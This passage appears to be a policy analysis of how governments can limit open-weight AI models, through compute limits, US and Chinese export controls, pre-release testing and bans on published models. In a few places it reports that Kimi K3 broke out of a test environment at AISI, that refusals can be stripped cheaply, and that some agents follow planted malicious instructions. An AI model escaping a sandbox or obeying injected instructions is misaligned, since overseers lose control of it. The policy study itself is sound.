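Limits on data centres work best if a large training run must happen in one place. Normally it must, because the chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Since 2023, researchers have published methods that let groups of chips work separately for longer between exchanges. In an early experiment on small models, Google DeepMind cut the traffic between groups about 500-fold. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents.

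Prime Intellect's run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual estimate, less than a fiftieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Larger models are harder to train this way, and some of the computing power goes to waste. Post-training is easier to spread out, because separate groups of chips can attempt different tasks at the same time. Cursor did this openly with Composer 2 across the United States and Europe, for ordinary commercial reasons.

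For a regulator, the main consequence is that the size of a single building is becoming a weaker guide to the size of a training run. Several countermeasures are possible, each with a cost:

- Count by developer instead of by site. BIS's provision on linked data centres goes part of the way, but a full count would need cloud companies in different countries to compare their customer lists, which privacy and competition law may restrict.
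- Lower the limit for each site. At a tenth of the current level, about 75 H100s, a regulator would have to deal with many universities and small companies that pose no risk.
- Track chips from the factory onward. This doesn't depend on how a developer arranges its training, but it misses chips that are already in use and those made in China.
- Protect and reward people who report breaches. A run across many sites involves more operators, engineers and invoices than one in a single building, so more people are in a position to notice it.

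None of these methods would detect every training run, but a developer that has to avoid all of them will train more slowly and spend more, which may be enough if the government's aim is delay.

### Denying compute or attaching safety conditions to it

The November rule aims to keep computing power from Chinese companies because of their nationality. A Chinese developer that tests its models carefully and keeps dangerous ones private faces the same limit as one that publishes everything. The rule may delay dangerous models, but it gives no developer a reason to behave more safely.

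A government could instead let a foreign developer use the chips only if it meets safety requirements. Under the example rule, a licence to rent a large cluster could require the developer to submit each model for testing before publishing its weights. The data centre would have to end the developer's access if it broke the agreement.

No government is known to have such a rule. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest, since officials would have considered "the security requirements agreed to by the recipient", as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes. Those requirements were meant to protect chips and model weights from theft or diversion, not to make anyone test a model, and the rule is no longer in force. In January 2026 the United States published conditions for licensing the sale of some advanced chips to China. Under the terms in the Federal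 Register (2026), a seller may ship at most half as many units of a product to China and Macau as to US customers, buyers must screen for unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment of chips before export. The terms do not require anyone to test the models that buyers train on the chips.

These examples show that BIS can attach detailed conditions to a licence. Its case-by-case review of data centres would probably let it add a safety condition without a new rule, if its legal authority over remote access holds up. Conditions are easier to enforce on rented computing power than on chip sales, because an operator can stop a service in a day, while a government can't take back chips that have reached another country.

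If Moonshot kept its overseas compute and its six-month interval between releases but had to wait three months for a test before each one, it could train the next model during the wait. Releases would still come every six months, but each would come three months later than it would have without the test.

| Arrangement | Shortest wait for a Moonshot equivalent | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
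| Overseas compute without conditions | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| No overseas compute | 4 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| Overseas compute with a three-month test | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |

On these assumptions, the test delays the average equivalent as much as a complete denial does. It also lengthens the shortest wait, which defenders have to plan for, and gives the government a chance to stop a model that fails.

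The developer could still break its word by publishing an untested model and accepting the loss of its overseas compute. Moonshot would then gain three months once, but each later major release would take twice as long, so it would lose more than it gained as long as it needs American chips. That loss will shrink as Huawei's chips improve, so the United States would get better terms now than in a few years. Denying access completely would give up this influence, because a developer that has already lost its access has nothing more to lose by publishing.

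Supporters of denial can reasonably reply that a test before public release does nothing about a model that a rival state's army uses privately. BIS justifies its rule by the military and intelligence uses of advanced models, including weapons development and cyber-espionage. Conditional access would also help Chinese developers compete. Beijing might forbid them to give unpublished models to an American agency, much as it blocked the sale of Manus, so the two sides would probably need a tester that both accept.

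A country that hosts data centres could set such conditions without waiting for the US government to act. Malaysia, for example, has direct authority over the operators on its territory and could let them rent large clusters only to developers that agree to testing. If it acted alone, it would risk losing the business to its neighbours, and it would still need American licences for its chips.

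## Controlling weights before they are published

Chip controls may slow a Chinese laboratory down, but they can't stop it from uploading a finished model. The government of the country where the developer works is best placed to do that, because it can order the staff to wait and punish them if they publish anyway. For open-weight models, that country is usually China. Stanford researcher Graham Webster wrote in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (Transpacifica, July 2026) that Chinese laboratories provide practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models.

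The American and Chinese governments used this power in almost opposite ways in 2026. The United States briefly restricted foreigners' use of two closed models, and its export law exempts weights that anyone can download. China proposed licences for exporting the most advanced weights but would still let foreigners use hosted Chinese models.

### What American export law covers

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, apply to software and technology as well as goods. The weights of a closed model probably count as technology. An American developer that gives them to a foreign company is therefore exporting them, and BIS can require a licence. But the regulations exempt published software and technology, so once a developer posts its weights for anyone to download, BIS cannot restrict who gets them.

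The exemption makes sense for material already in circulation, because a licence could no longer keep it from anyone. It is less suited to the days before a release, when a licence would be most useful. American export law does not generally make developers ask permission to publish weights, and no court has settled whether BIS could order a developer to withhold them. The developer would probably argue that such an order violated its freedom of speech.

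The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have imposed the first American export controls on model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The rule created a category, 4E091, for closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for excluding publicly released weights, which left most open development outside it. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so a single open release anywhere could have freed several closed models from control. Biden administration officials had judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being.

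Companies never had to comply. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS lost the only category on its control list written for weights, so when the government wanted to restrict two models a year later, it had to look for another legal basis.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two closed models, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States. It did so in an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell one company in confidence that a particular export requires a licence, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

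Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two powers the letter cited. One is a rule on exports to military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The letter covered both sending the models abroad and "releasing" them to foreign nationals in the United States, under the deemed-export doctrine that complicates biological testing. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served, or why a rule about a few countries should apply to every foreign national.

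*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too, including anyone using the models for defence. A Shenzhen city trade bulletin of 6 July, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), lists the Commerce Department's withdrawal of the order, which removed the legal obstacle to the models' return after at most 24 days.

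Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order. The timing drew attention to how little the order could do about open models. But GLM-5.2 was no replacement for the two models Anthropic had switched off, since its cyber skills were roughly level with those of closed models from February or earlier. The episode is better evidence about the American government's legal power than about how open and closed models compare in ability. The government could cut off Anthropic's customers everywhere with one letter, but it had no comparable way to delay a release from Beijing.

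#### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order's weakest point was the claim that a company exports a model by letting someone use it. A deemed export requires a release of technology. In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count as a release, and that potential access does not count because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. BIS had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

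The government could answer that access to a model counts as release because it makes distillation possible. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, which the regulations exclude from deemed exports even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make handing over object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model one either.

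The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. This would support restrictions on some answers, such as instructions for building a weapon, but the letter named whole models and no particular answers.

Sanctions law reaches further in some ways, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict certain cloud services for Russia. But the statute forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The company Legion Legaltech made that argument in a lawsuit on 23 June. Because the order was withdrawn, a court might not decide the question. Until Congress settles it, the government would have a much stronger legal case for controlling a private transfer of weights than for controlling hosted use.

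#### The voluntary review

The United States also has a voluntary government review of new models for serious risks. In August 2026, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argued for extending the review to open-weight models, which it excluded at the time. CAISI has tested several open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but its published assessments came after release, too late to affect who had the weights. A review limited to closed models covers only those that developers can still fix or withdraw if testers miss something.

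### China's draft export controls

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American assets were sold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Six of the AI items would be prohibited and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

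The main AI items are as follows.

| Export prohibited | Export licence required |
|---|---|
| AI technology that generates malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if it can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Core technology of the most advanced large models, including their weights |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Large models trained on "important data", with some exceptions |
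| High-performance AI agents for use in those sensitive systems | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, above set performance levels |
| Some systems for checking whether content is authentic | Designs for advanced AI and memory chips, and technology for computing clusters |

The ministry said the malicious-code ban would keep such technology from "non-state actors or malicious entities", according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Other items are more commercial. ChinaTalk (2026) interprets the controls on frontier models and chip designs as mainly protecting intellectual property, though it adds that Xi Jinping treats intellectual property as part of national security. Only the items on malicious code and software flaws resemble the example rule.

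#### Which models would need a licence

A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten. The licence would cover the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster.

No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 FLOP. The largest had used about a fifth of that, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. Four had at least two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion. A developer can also build a model just under the limit.

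Zhipu had no model above either numerical threshold. GLM-5.3, which CAISI called the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, would therefore need a licence only if it ranked in a top ten or met one of the other criteria. Parameter counts are easy for a regulator to check, but they are a poor substitute for testing what a model can do.

The ranking condition is broad enough to include GLM-5.3 and many other models. It refers to mainstream Chinese and foreign evaluations of overall performance, specialised skills, usage, safety, training efficiency and other measures, without naming a particular ranking. An otherwise unremarkable model could qualify because many people use it. A developer may not know whether its model is ninth or eleventh until a rival launches one, which makes it hard to plan a release.

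#### Open release and hosted use

Despite the licence requirement, the draft would still allow most open releases. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt. In answers to journalists published in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry promised automatic licences for new releases, which it said would essentially allow export as soon as the company files. Automatic licences would not help with prohibited items, because Chinese law provides no licence for them.

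Much therefore depends on whether a general-purpose model that can write attack code counts as prohibited malicious-code technology. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think it may matter whether a system is mainly intended for use against sensitive targets. A developer could argue that its model is intended for ordinary programming, or avoid the dispute by removing the model's ability to write attack code.

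Foreigners could keep using hosted models through an app, a website or an API, because the ministry does not consider this a transfer of the model. Putting a licensed model on servers abroad would count as an export, although a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Giving the weights to a foreign customer to run would also count as an export, even if the developer kept all its intellectual property.

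The two countries' rules compare as follows.

| What the developer does | United States | China, under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a hosted model | Usually free, but BIS required a licence for two models in June 2026 | Free |
| Gives closed weights to a foreign company | Usually free since BIS dropped the 2025 rule, with exceptions for some countries and users | Licence for the most advanced models |
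| Publishes new weights | Usually free | Automatic licence for the most advanced models, but no export of prohibited technology |
| Leaves published weights online | Exempt | Exempt |

China's distinction between hosting and publishing makes more sense for a government worried about misuse, because only publication is irreversible. But the licence is granted automatically to everyone who files, which removes much of this advantage, because officials learn about a release without being able to stop it.

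#### Registration and the end of the consultation

One part of the announcement took effect at once and applies until the revised catalogue is in force. Companies must register with the ministry before exporting the listed technologies, and must also register exports already under way. The requirement applies if they transfer ownership of the technology abroad, license it for use abroad, let a foreign party take control of the company that owns it, or receive a specific instruction from the ministry. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision with such an interim system and notes that the provision on foreign control covers deals like Meta's purchase of Manus.

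Registration has not stopped open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had both registered and completed open releases by 22 October, according to a state media account quoted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had an interest in making the system look easy to comply with, but the releases were public. ChinaTalk points out that the draft may speed up some releases, because a company that publishes before the final rules arrive would be exempt.

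The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defended the controls as routine. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal on 3 December. Exporters must register in the meantime, even though the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the scope of both the technologies and the activities remains unsettled.

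### Chinese models with weaker cyber skills or no weights

Several Chinese developers became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were worse at cyberattacks and better at cyber defence. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Moonshot made similar changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

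Ding and Anderson describe these changes as following the October draft, and there is a plausible connection. The malicious-code ban gives developers a reason to remove attack skills, and the exemption for hosted services gives them a reason to keep weights private. But the timing fits other explanations at least as well:

- Alibaba had already kept its best model private for the first time by April. Webster judged that this was a business decision, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu kept publishing theirs.
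- Zhipu held back GLM-5.3 for safety work in August, two months before the draft.
- Tencent released Hy4 about three weeks after the draft. Three weeks is enough time to add refusals, but probably not to remove attack material from the training data and train a large model again.
- Attackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at AISI. Either incident could have worried a developer with foreign customers.

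Government pressure could still have come before the draft. According to a Reuters report that Webster analyses, the Commerce Ministry had already met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu by July to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Even Zhipu's delay in August could be partly due to those meetings. The draft probably reinforced a change that had already begun. Comparing the versions these companies offer inside and outside China would help identify the cause, because a company responding only to an export rule would have little reason to weaken a model for its domestic customers.

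Ding and Anderson give no test results, so the size of the reductions is unknown. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing attack material from training is a good balance between cost and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk. The change still weakens the common American assumption that the US can't risk regulating AI because China won't, which an essay in Lawfare lists as one of two fallacies of US policy. China has now at least drafted controls, and some of its developers are weakening models they could have released at full strength.

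### A release decision under the example rule

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights and its home government applies the example rule. Testers run the model against a simulated network 20 times. They then train the model further to remove its refusals and restore any missing skills, as an attacker with the weights could, and repeat the test. The rule allows at most one success in 20. The following results are invented.

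| Version | Successes as delivered | Successes after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Full model trained to refuse attacks | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Model trained without attack material | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Only the right-hand column matters for published weights, so training the full model to refuse attacks doesn't help. The left-hand column is more informative for a hosted model, since customers can't retrain it unless the provider lets them.

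The pass mark also needs care, because a model that succeeds once in only 20 attempts could have a true success rate of about one in five. Even a true rate of one in 20 may be too high when attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that one attempt with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19, so an attacker could make 50 attempts for about $60 and, at a success rate of one in 20, would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The true risk would be lower on real networks, where defenders might notice the failures. The government should decide how many attempts it assumes an attacker will make before it chooses a pass mark.

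The developer then has four choices.

| Choice | What attackers can get | Can the developer reverse it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Every ability, in private | No | Lasting harm if the test missed something |
| Delay, then full release | The same, some months later | Only during the delay | Lost time and users |
| Release with reduced ability | Whatever further training can restore | No | Defenders lose useful skills too |
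| Hosted access only | What gets past the provider's checks | Yes | Users depend on the provider |

Delaying release works best when the danger comes from flaws that defenders can find and repair in the time available. If the model can also discover new flaws, it will still be dangerous and still fail the test after a three-month wait.

Reducing an ability is difficult. GLM-5.3 gained its new skills from about two months of post-training, so a skilled team could restore much of a weakened model's ability with further training. Someone with less skill and money might not manage it, so the testers' budget for further training should match that of the attackers the rule is meant to stop. Reducing the ability also hurts defenders, because finding a flaw to repair it takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit.

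A developer that hosts a model instead of publishing its weights can still publish them later or withdraw the model. Anthropic's shutdown in June showed how quickly a provider can withdraw a closed model everywhere. However, developers that publish weights to win users and a reputation abroad would lose much of that benefit if they switched to hosted access, and they would still need to protect the weights from theft.

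With these test results, the government could let the developer publish the version trained without attack material and offer the full model only to vetted defenders through hosted access. It would review the restriction on the full model when another laboratory published an equally capable model, since the restriction would then protect very little. Releasing the full model automatically would be a mistake, because one careless laboratory's release would then allow all the others to publish similar models.

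### The case against restricting releases

The US government has considered going further than a test. According to an essay in Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft, which hosts such models, would lose business under such restrictions, though that doesn't determine whether the signatories are right.

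#### Competition

Free models put pressure on the prices of closed ones and let small companies build products they could not otherwise afford. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues that this pressure discourages investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. The version on Truth on the Market adds that free substitutes pose little threat if customers still want to pay for the best models, and that if they don't, customers have decided the extra ability is not worth the price.

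That is a good answer to Ball, but it doesn't address misuse. A hospital that loses its records in an attack has no part in the sale between a developer and its customers, so the price of the model doesn't reflect the hospital's loss. On security, the essay argues that a mix of open and closed models spreads defensive tools more widely. How much this helps depends on how fast defenders can use those tools, and there is better evidence that Mozilla can use them quickly than that hospitals can.

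Trade policy complicates the argument. Bessent treated cheap Chinese models partly as a commercial problem when he said that "open source is not open season on American IP." A restriction written to address that problem would apply to safe and dangerous Chinese models alike and give their developers no reason to test them.

#### Research

Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model in ways a hosted one doesn't allow, such as changing its weights and observing the effect. Export licences would be especially damaging to this research. One Just Security essay argues that licences would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy open access and do little to stop misuse at home. It recommends judging each model separately.

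The example rule judges each model separately. Anyone can download a model that passes, with no identity checks, and most research doesn't need the few that fail. Researchers who study dangerous abilities do need them, but they could work with the weights inside facilities run by the developer or a government. This would be slower, and it would let the developer choose its critics unless someone else decided who got access.

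#### Independence from foreign suppliers

Most governments, universities and small companies will never be able to train a frontier model. According to another Just Security essay, many of them can't rely entirely on closed systems either, and they would turn to Chinese models if the United States shut down its own open-weight development. The order of 12 June made this argument much stronger. Customers in allied countries lost access to two models because of a letter their governments had no part in, and no contract with Anthropic could have prevented it.

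Chinese weights offer only partial independence. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty for Indian companies that rely on DeepSeek and Alibaba. Beijing can't switch off a model that an Indian bank has already downloaded, but it could deny the bank the next one. The bank's copy would then fall behind within months, though an old model is good enough for many routine tasks.

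A government that restricts releases could weaken this objection by promising to notify foreign customers before it cuts off hosted access, and by publishing the test so that they can see which models are likely to fail. The United States did neither in June.

#### Testing without a ban

Tech Policy Press takes a middle position. It calls banning open models, foreign or domestic, a terrible idea, but says this doesn't justify exempting them from duties to reduce risk. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, similarly proposes better technical safeguards, preparing society for misuse, and new standards for open release.

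Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether developers can build safeguards that someone with the weights can't undo. If they can, they could publish very capable models with the dangerous skills removed, and critics of restriction would lose little. Otherwise, the government has to choose between restricting the most dangerous models to hosted access and accepting that attackers will have them.

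## Limiting harm after weights are published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users can cheaply remove the built-in safeguards. It cost an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model on harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to the House committees' November report, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A government can still regulate the companies and people on its territory who distribute, run or use the model.

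### Who is still within reach

Suppose a published foreign model fails the test in the example rule, and the government puts it on a list of banned models. The government could then impose duties on six groups.

| Group | Possible duty | Whom it would stop | Whom it would not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Remove listed models and known derivatives | Casual downloaders and most companies | People who have a copy or find one elsewhere |
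| Cloud companies | Stop offering listed models, and check who rents many chips | Users without their own hardware | States with their own chips, and customers of foreign clouds |
| App stores | Remove apps that run on listed models | Ordinary phone users | Anyone who uses a website or the weights |
| Businesses that build on models | Know which model they use, and drop listed ones | Companies with offices and customers in the country | Attackers working in private |
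| Public buyers | Refuse products that contain listed models | Government suppliers | Companies that sell only to private customers |
| Users | Face prosecution for using a listed model | People who fear being caught | Anonymous or foreign attackers |

A hosting site can remove the original model within minutes of an order, but altered copies are harder to find. The site can recognise an identical file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, but further training or compression changes the hash. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, too many for its staff to check by hand. A single site that ignores the list of banned models can also serve everyone the others turn away, as can a DNA supplier that doesn't screen its orders.

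Some cloud companies offer ready-to-use models, as Microsoft does with Kimi K2.5, so they know which model a customer is using and can stop offering it. A company that only rents out machines usually can't see what its customers run on them, but it could check the identity of anyone who rents enough chips to run a large model, and close an account when investigators link it to an attack. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024.

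Removing an app puts pressure on a developer that wants ordinary customers, as DeepSeek did in South Korea.

A government can easily reach businesses that build on a foreign model, even if the developer has never been in the country. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and that both Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees they had never paid a Chinese developer. An order to Airbnb would affect the copies it already has, whereas a fine on Alibaba would not. DoorDash, which has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. A ban on business use therefore needs a transition period for models that companies adopted lawfully.

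Government buyers have been the first to restrict Chinese models. AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025) reports that by June 2025 some federal agencies and several American states had banned DeepSeek from government devices. A Department of Homeland Security order has since excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the House committees want to extend the exclusion to all Chinese models and to work done under federal contracts, and to ensure that no agency's cybersecurity grants pay for such models. They would allow a narrow set of waivers.

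Purchasing rules can also affect what companies sell outside government, since a supplier may not want to maintain one product for federal customers and another for everyone else. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. No ban required Cursor to switch, but it had another reason to do so because its new owner, SpaceX, develops its own Grok models.

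The proposed federal bans depend on a model's country of origin. A purchasing rule based on the example test would allow harmless Chinese models and exclude a dangerous American one.

### Whether a ban would stop only law-abiding users

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in Tech Policy Press in August 2026 that safety reviews need to be backed by a ban on models that fail them, including open-weight ones. He reasons that people have to get a banned model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service such as Amazon's, and that American law can reach both. In his view, the ban would drive the model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies and users.

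MacCarthy quotes the usual objection from the AI reporter Tony Peng. Peng says that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while attackers abroad could still download the model. MacCarthy replies that gun owners make the same argument against gun laws, and that governments ban many things that some people do anyway.

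The two arguments make different predictions about who would obey. Four kinds of user illustrate them.

| User | How it would normally run the model | What the ban changes |
|---|---|---|
| A bank | On a large cloud service or its own servers, under the eye of auditors | It stops using the model |
| A start-up | On rented chips, with weights from a download site | It stops, or moves to a foreign host and risks losing customers and investors |
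| A petty criminal | The same way, or by paying someone else for access | He needs a false identity, a foreign host or a criminal service |
| A foreign intelligence service | On its own chips, from its own copy | Nothing |

Peng is right about the intelligence service, and everyone agrees about the bank. The disagreement is over the petty criminal, and the answer depends largely on the size of the model. A model with two trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, still takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which is more than twelve of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold. Few criminals own such hardware, so they have to rent it, and MacCarthy's ban would make renting slower, more expensive and riskier. His case is weaker for smaller models, because compressed versions can run on an ordinary computer with free software.

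The ban would therefore stop far more people than Peng suggests, though not the most capable attackers. It would help a government reduce ransomware attacks on its hospitals, but would offer almost no protection against a foreign state attacking its power grid.

MacCarthy's comparison with guns is imperfect because police can seize a gun, whereas a seized computer may hold only one of thousands of copies of a model. He also cites copyright infringement, which remains common after decades of enforcement, and child abuse images. The law on child abuse images is stronger partly because nearly every country bans the images and large platforms look for known copies. There is no comparable agreement on AI models, and MacCarthy considers foreign data centres and users the real enforcement problem.

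Removal from hosting sites had a small trial in May 2025, when Civitai, an American site for image models, banned models made to imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. People had used many of these models to make sexual images without the subject's consent. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had reuploaded them. American law can reach Hugging Face too, so a legal duty on both sites could have closed that route, although Peng could cite the case as proof that copies survive.

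### Driving use out of sight

*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a different objection. If a government restricts open models without offering an alternative, people may turn to informal channels, smuggled hardware or foreign providers, and the authorities then see less than before. The paper cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

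The survey is evidence that people get around workplace bans, but some of the violations it counts are only suspected, and it doesn't measure harm. The argument also doesn't apply equally to all users. An attacker who runs the weights on his own machines is already out of sight, so a ban loses no information about him. It loses information about people who would otherwise have used the model through a cloud company, which can check requests and report suspicious accounts. For a model only slightly above the threshold, a government might learn more by requiring cloud companies to monitor its use than by ordering them to stop offering it.

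Price affects how many people would look for a way around a ban. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of the tokens that American users requested through OpenRouter. The House committees propose an American alternative, with public computing power, shared testing facilities, lawful use of leading American models' outputs for training, and federal agencies as early customers. Uren supports this proposal but finds the committees' account of the security risks vague by comparison.

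A cheap American model would probably make people less tempted to evade a ban. But it would be no safer in an attacker's hands, because anyone could strip its safeguards in the same way. The publicly funded models would need to pass the example test too.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* favors hardware safeguards, such as chips that can confirm what is running on them. Chips already in use lack such features, so these safeguards would do little to limit harm from models published in the next few years.

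### Testing without the developer's consent

Open weights have one advantage for a regulator, who can test them without asking the developer. In spring 2026 the European Commission could not test Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not given it access, but the British and American institutes needed no permission from Moonshot to test Kimi K3.

Testers who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, as an attacker would, and measure what the model can do without them. They also know exactly which version they tested, whereas a provider can change a hosted model after the test. Another government can repeat the test on the same file, which helps when countries don't trust each other's results.

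These tests can also be useful to deployers. In September 2025 the American institute, CAISI, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. Agents built on one of them, R1-0528, were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work as agents built on leading American models. If a bank lets such an agent read its customers' emails, an attacker could plant instructions in an email without using DeepSeek at all. The finding gives the bank's regulator a reason to demand safeguards from the bank, even if the regulator has no power over DeepSeek.

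A small country could afford to run such tests. Sixteen H100s could hold the two-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, a typical price in 2025, renting them for two weeks would cost between $11,000 and $16,000. Skilled testers are harder to find, and they need a secure place to work. Kimi K3 broke out of a British test environment, although, according to Ding and Anderson, it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

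Testers can also miss flaws. Bot Mutiny notes that the House committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A standard programming test would not include such requests. Since the weights are already public, a failed test can only guide what hosts, businesses and defenders do next.

### Why derivative models are hard to trace

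*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. If each of the 40 people who work on safety at the EU's AI Office checked one derivative a day, they would need about eleven years to check them all.

People who upload derivatives usually say which model they started from, but nothing forces them to. An investigator who has both sets of weights can compare them for similarities that are unlikely to arise by chance. A hosted product's weights stay private, so the investigator has to look for clues in the model's behaviour instead.

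Such clues are sometimes strong evidence that one model was derived from another. In 2024 a group that included Stanford students published Llama3-V, a model that could read images. Developers of a Chinese model, MiniCPM, noticed that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo strips, a skill they had taught their own model with unpublished data, and that it made the same mistakes as theirs. Two of the students apologised and the group withdrew the model. Most derivatives have no such distinctive skill, and in this case somebody who knew the original model looked closely at the derivative within days of its release.

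Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committees' twelve recommendations include a standard for recording where a model comes from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of components. If Cursor had supplied one with Composer 2, a customer would have seen Kimi K2.5 on it and could have checked whether a regulator had tested that model.

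The Trump administration has discussed the simpler measure of requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* attributes this to three unnamed people and says it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions. Customers would learn little about safety from a label that names only the country, and companies could comply without knowing which version of a model they run.

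Both proposals depend on honest declarations. They would work reasonably well for companies that face audits or want government contracts, but someone who prepares a model for criminals will not make a declaration. A false declaration would give prosecutors a simple offence to prove.

### Duties on people who modify models

People who modify a released model could also have duties. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out the case for and against regulating "downstream developers", meaning anyone who modifies another developer's model by further training or by adding tools.

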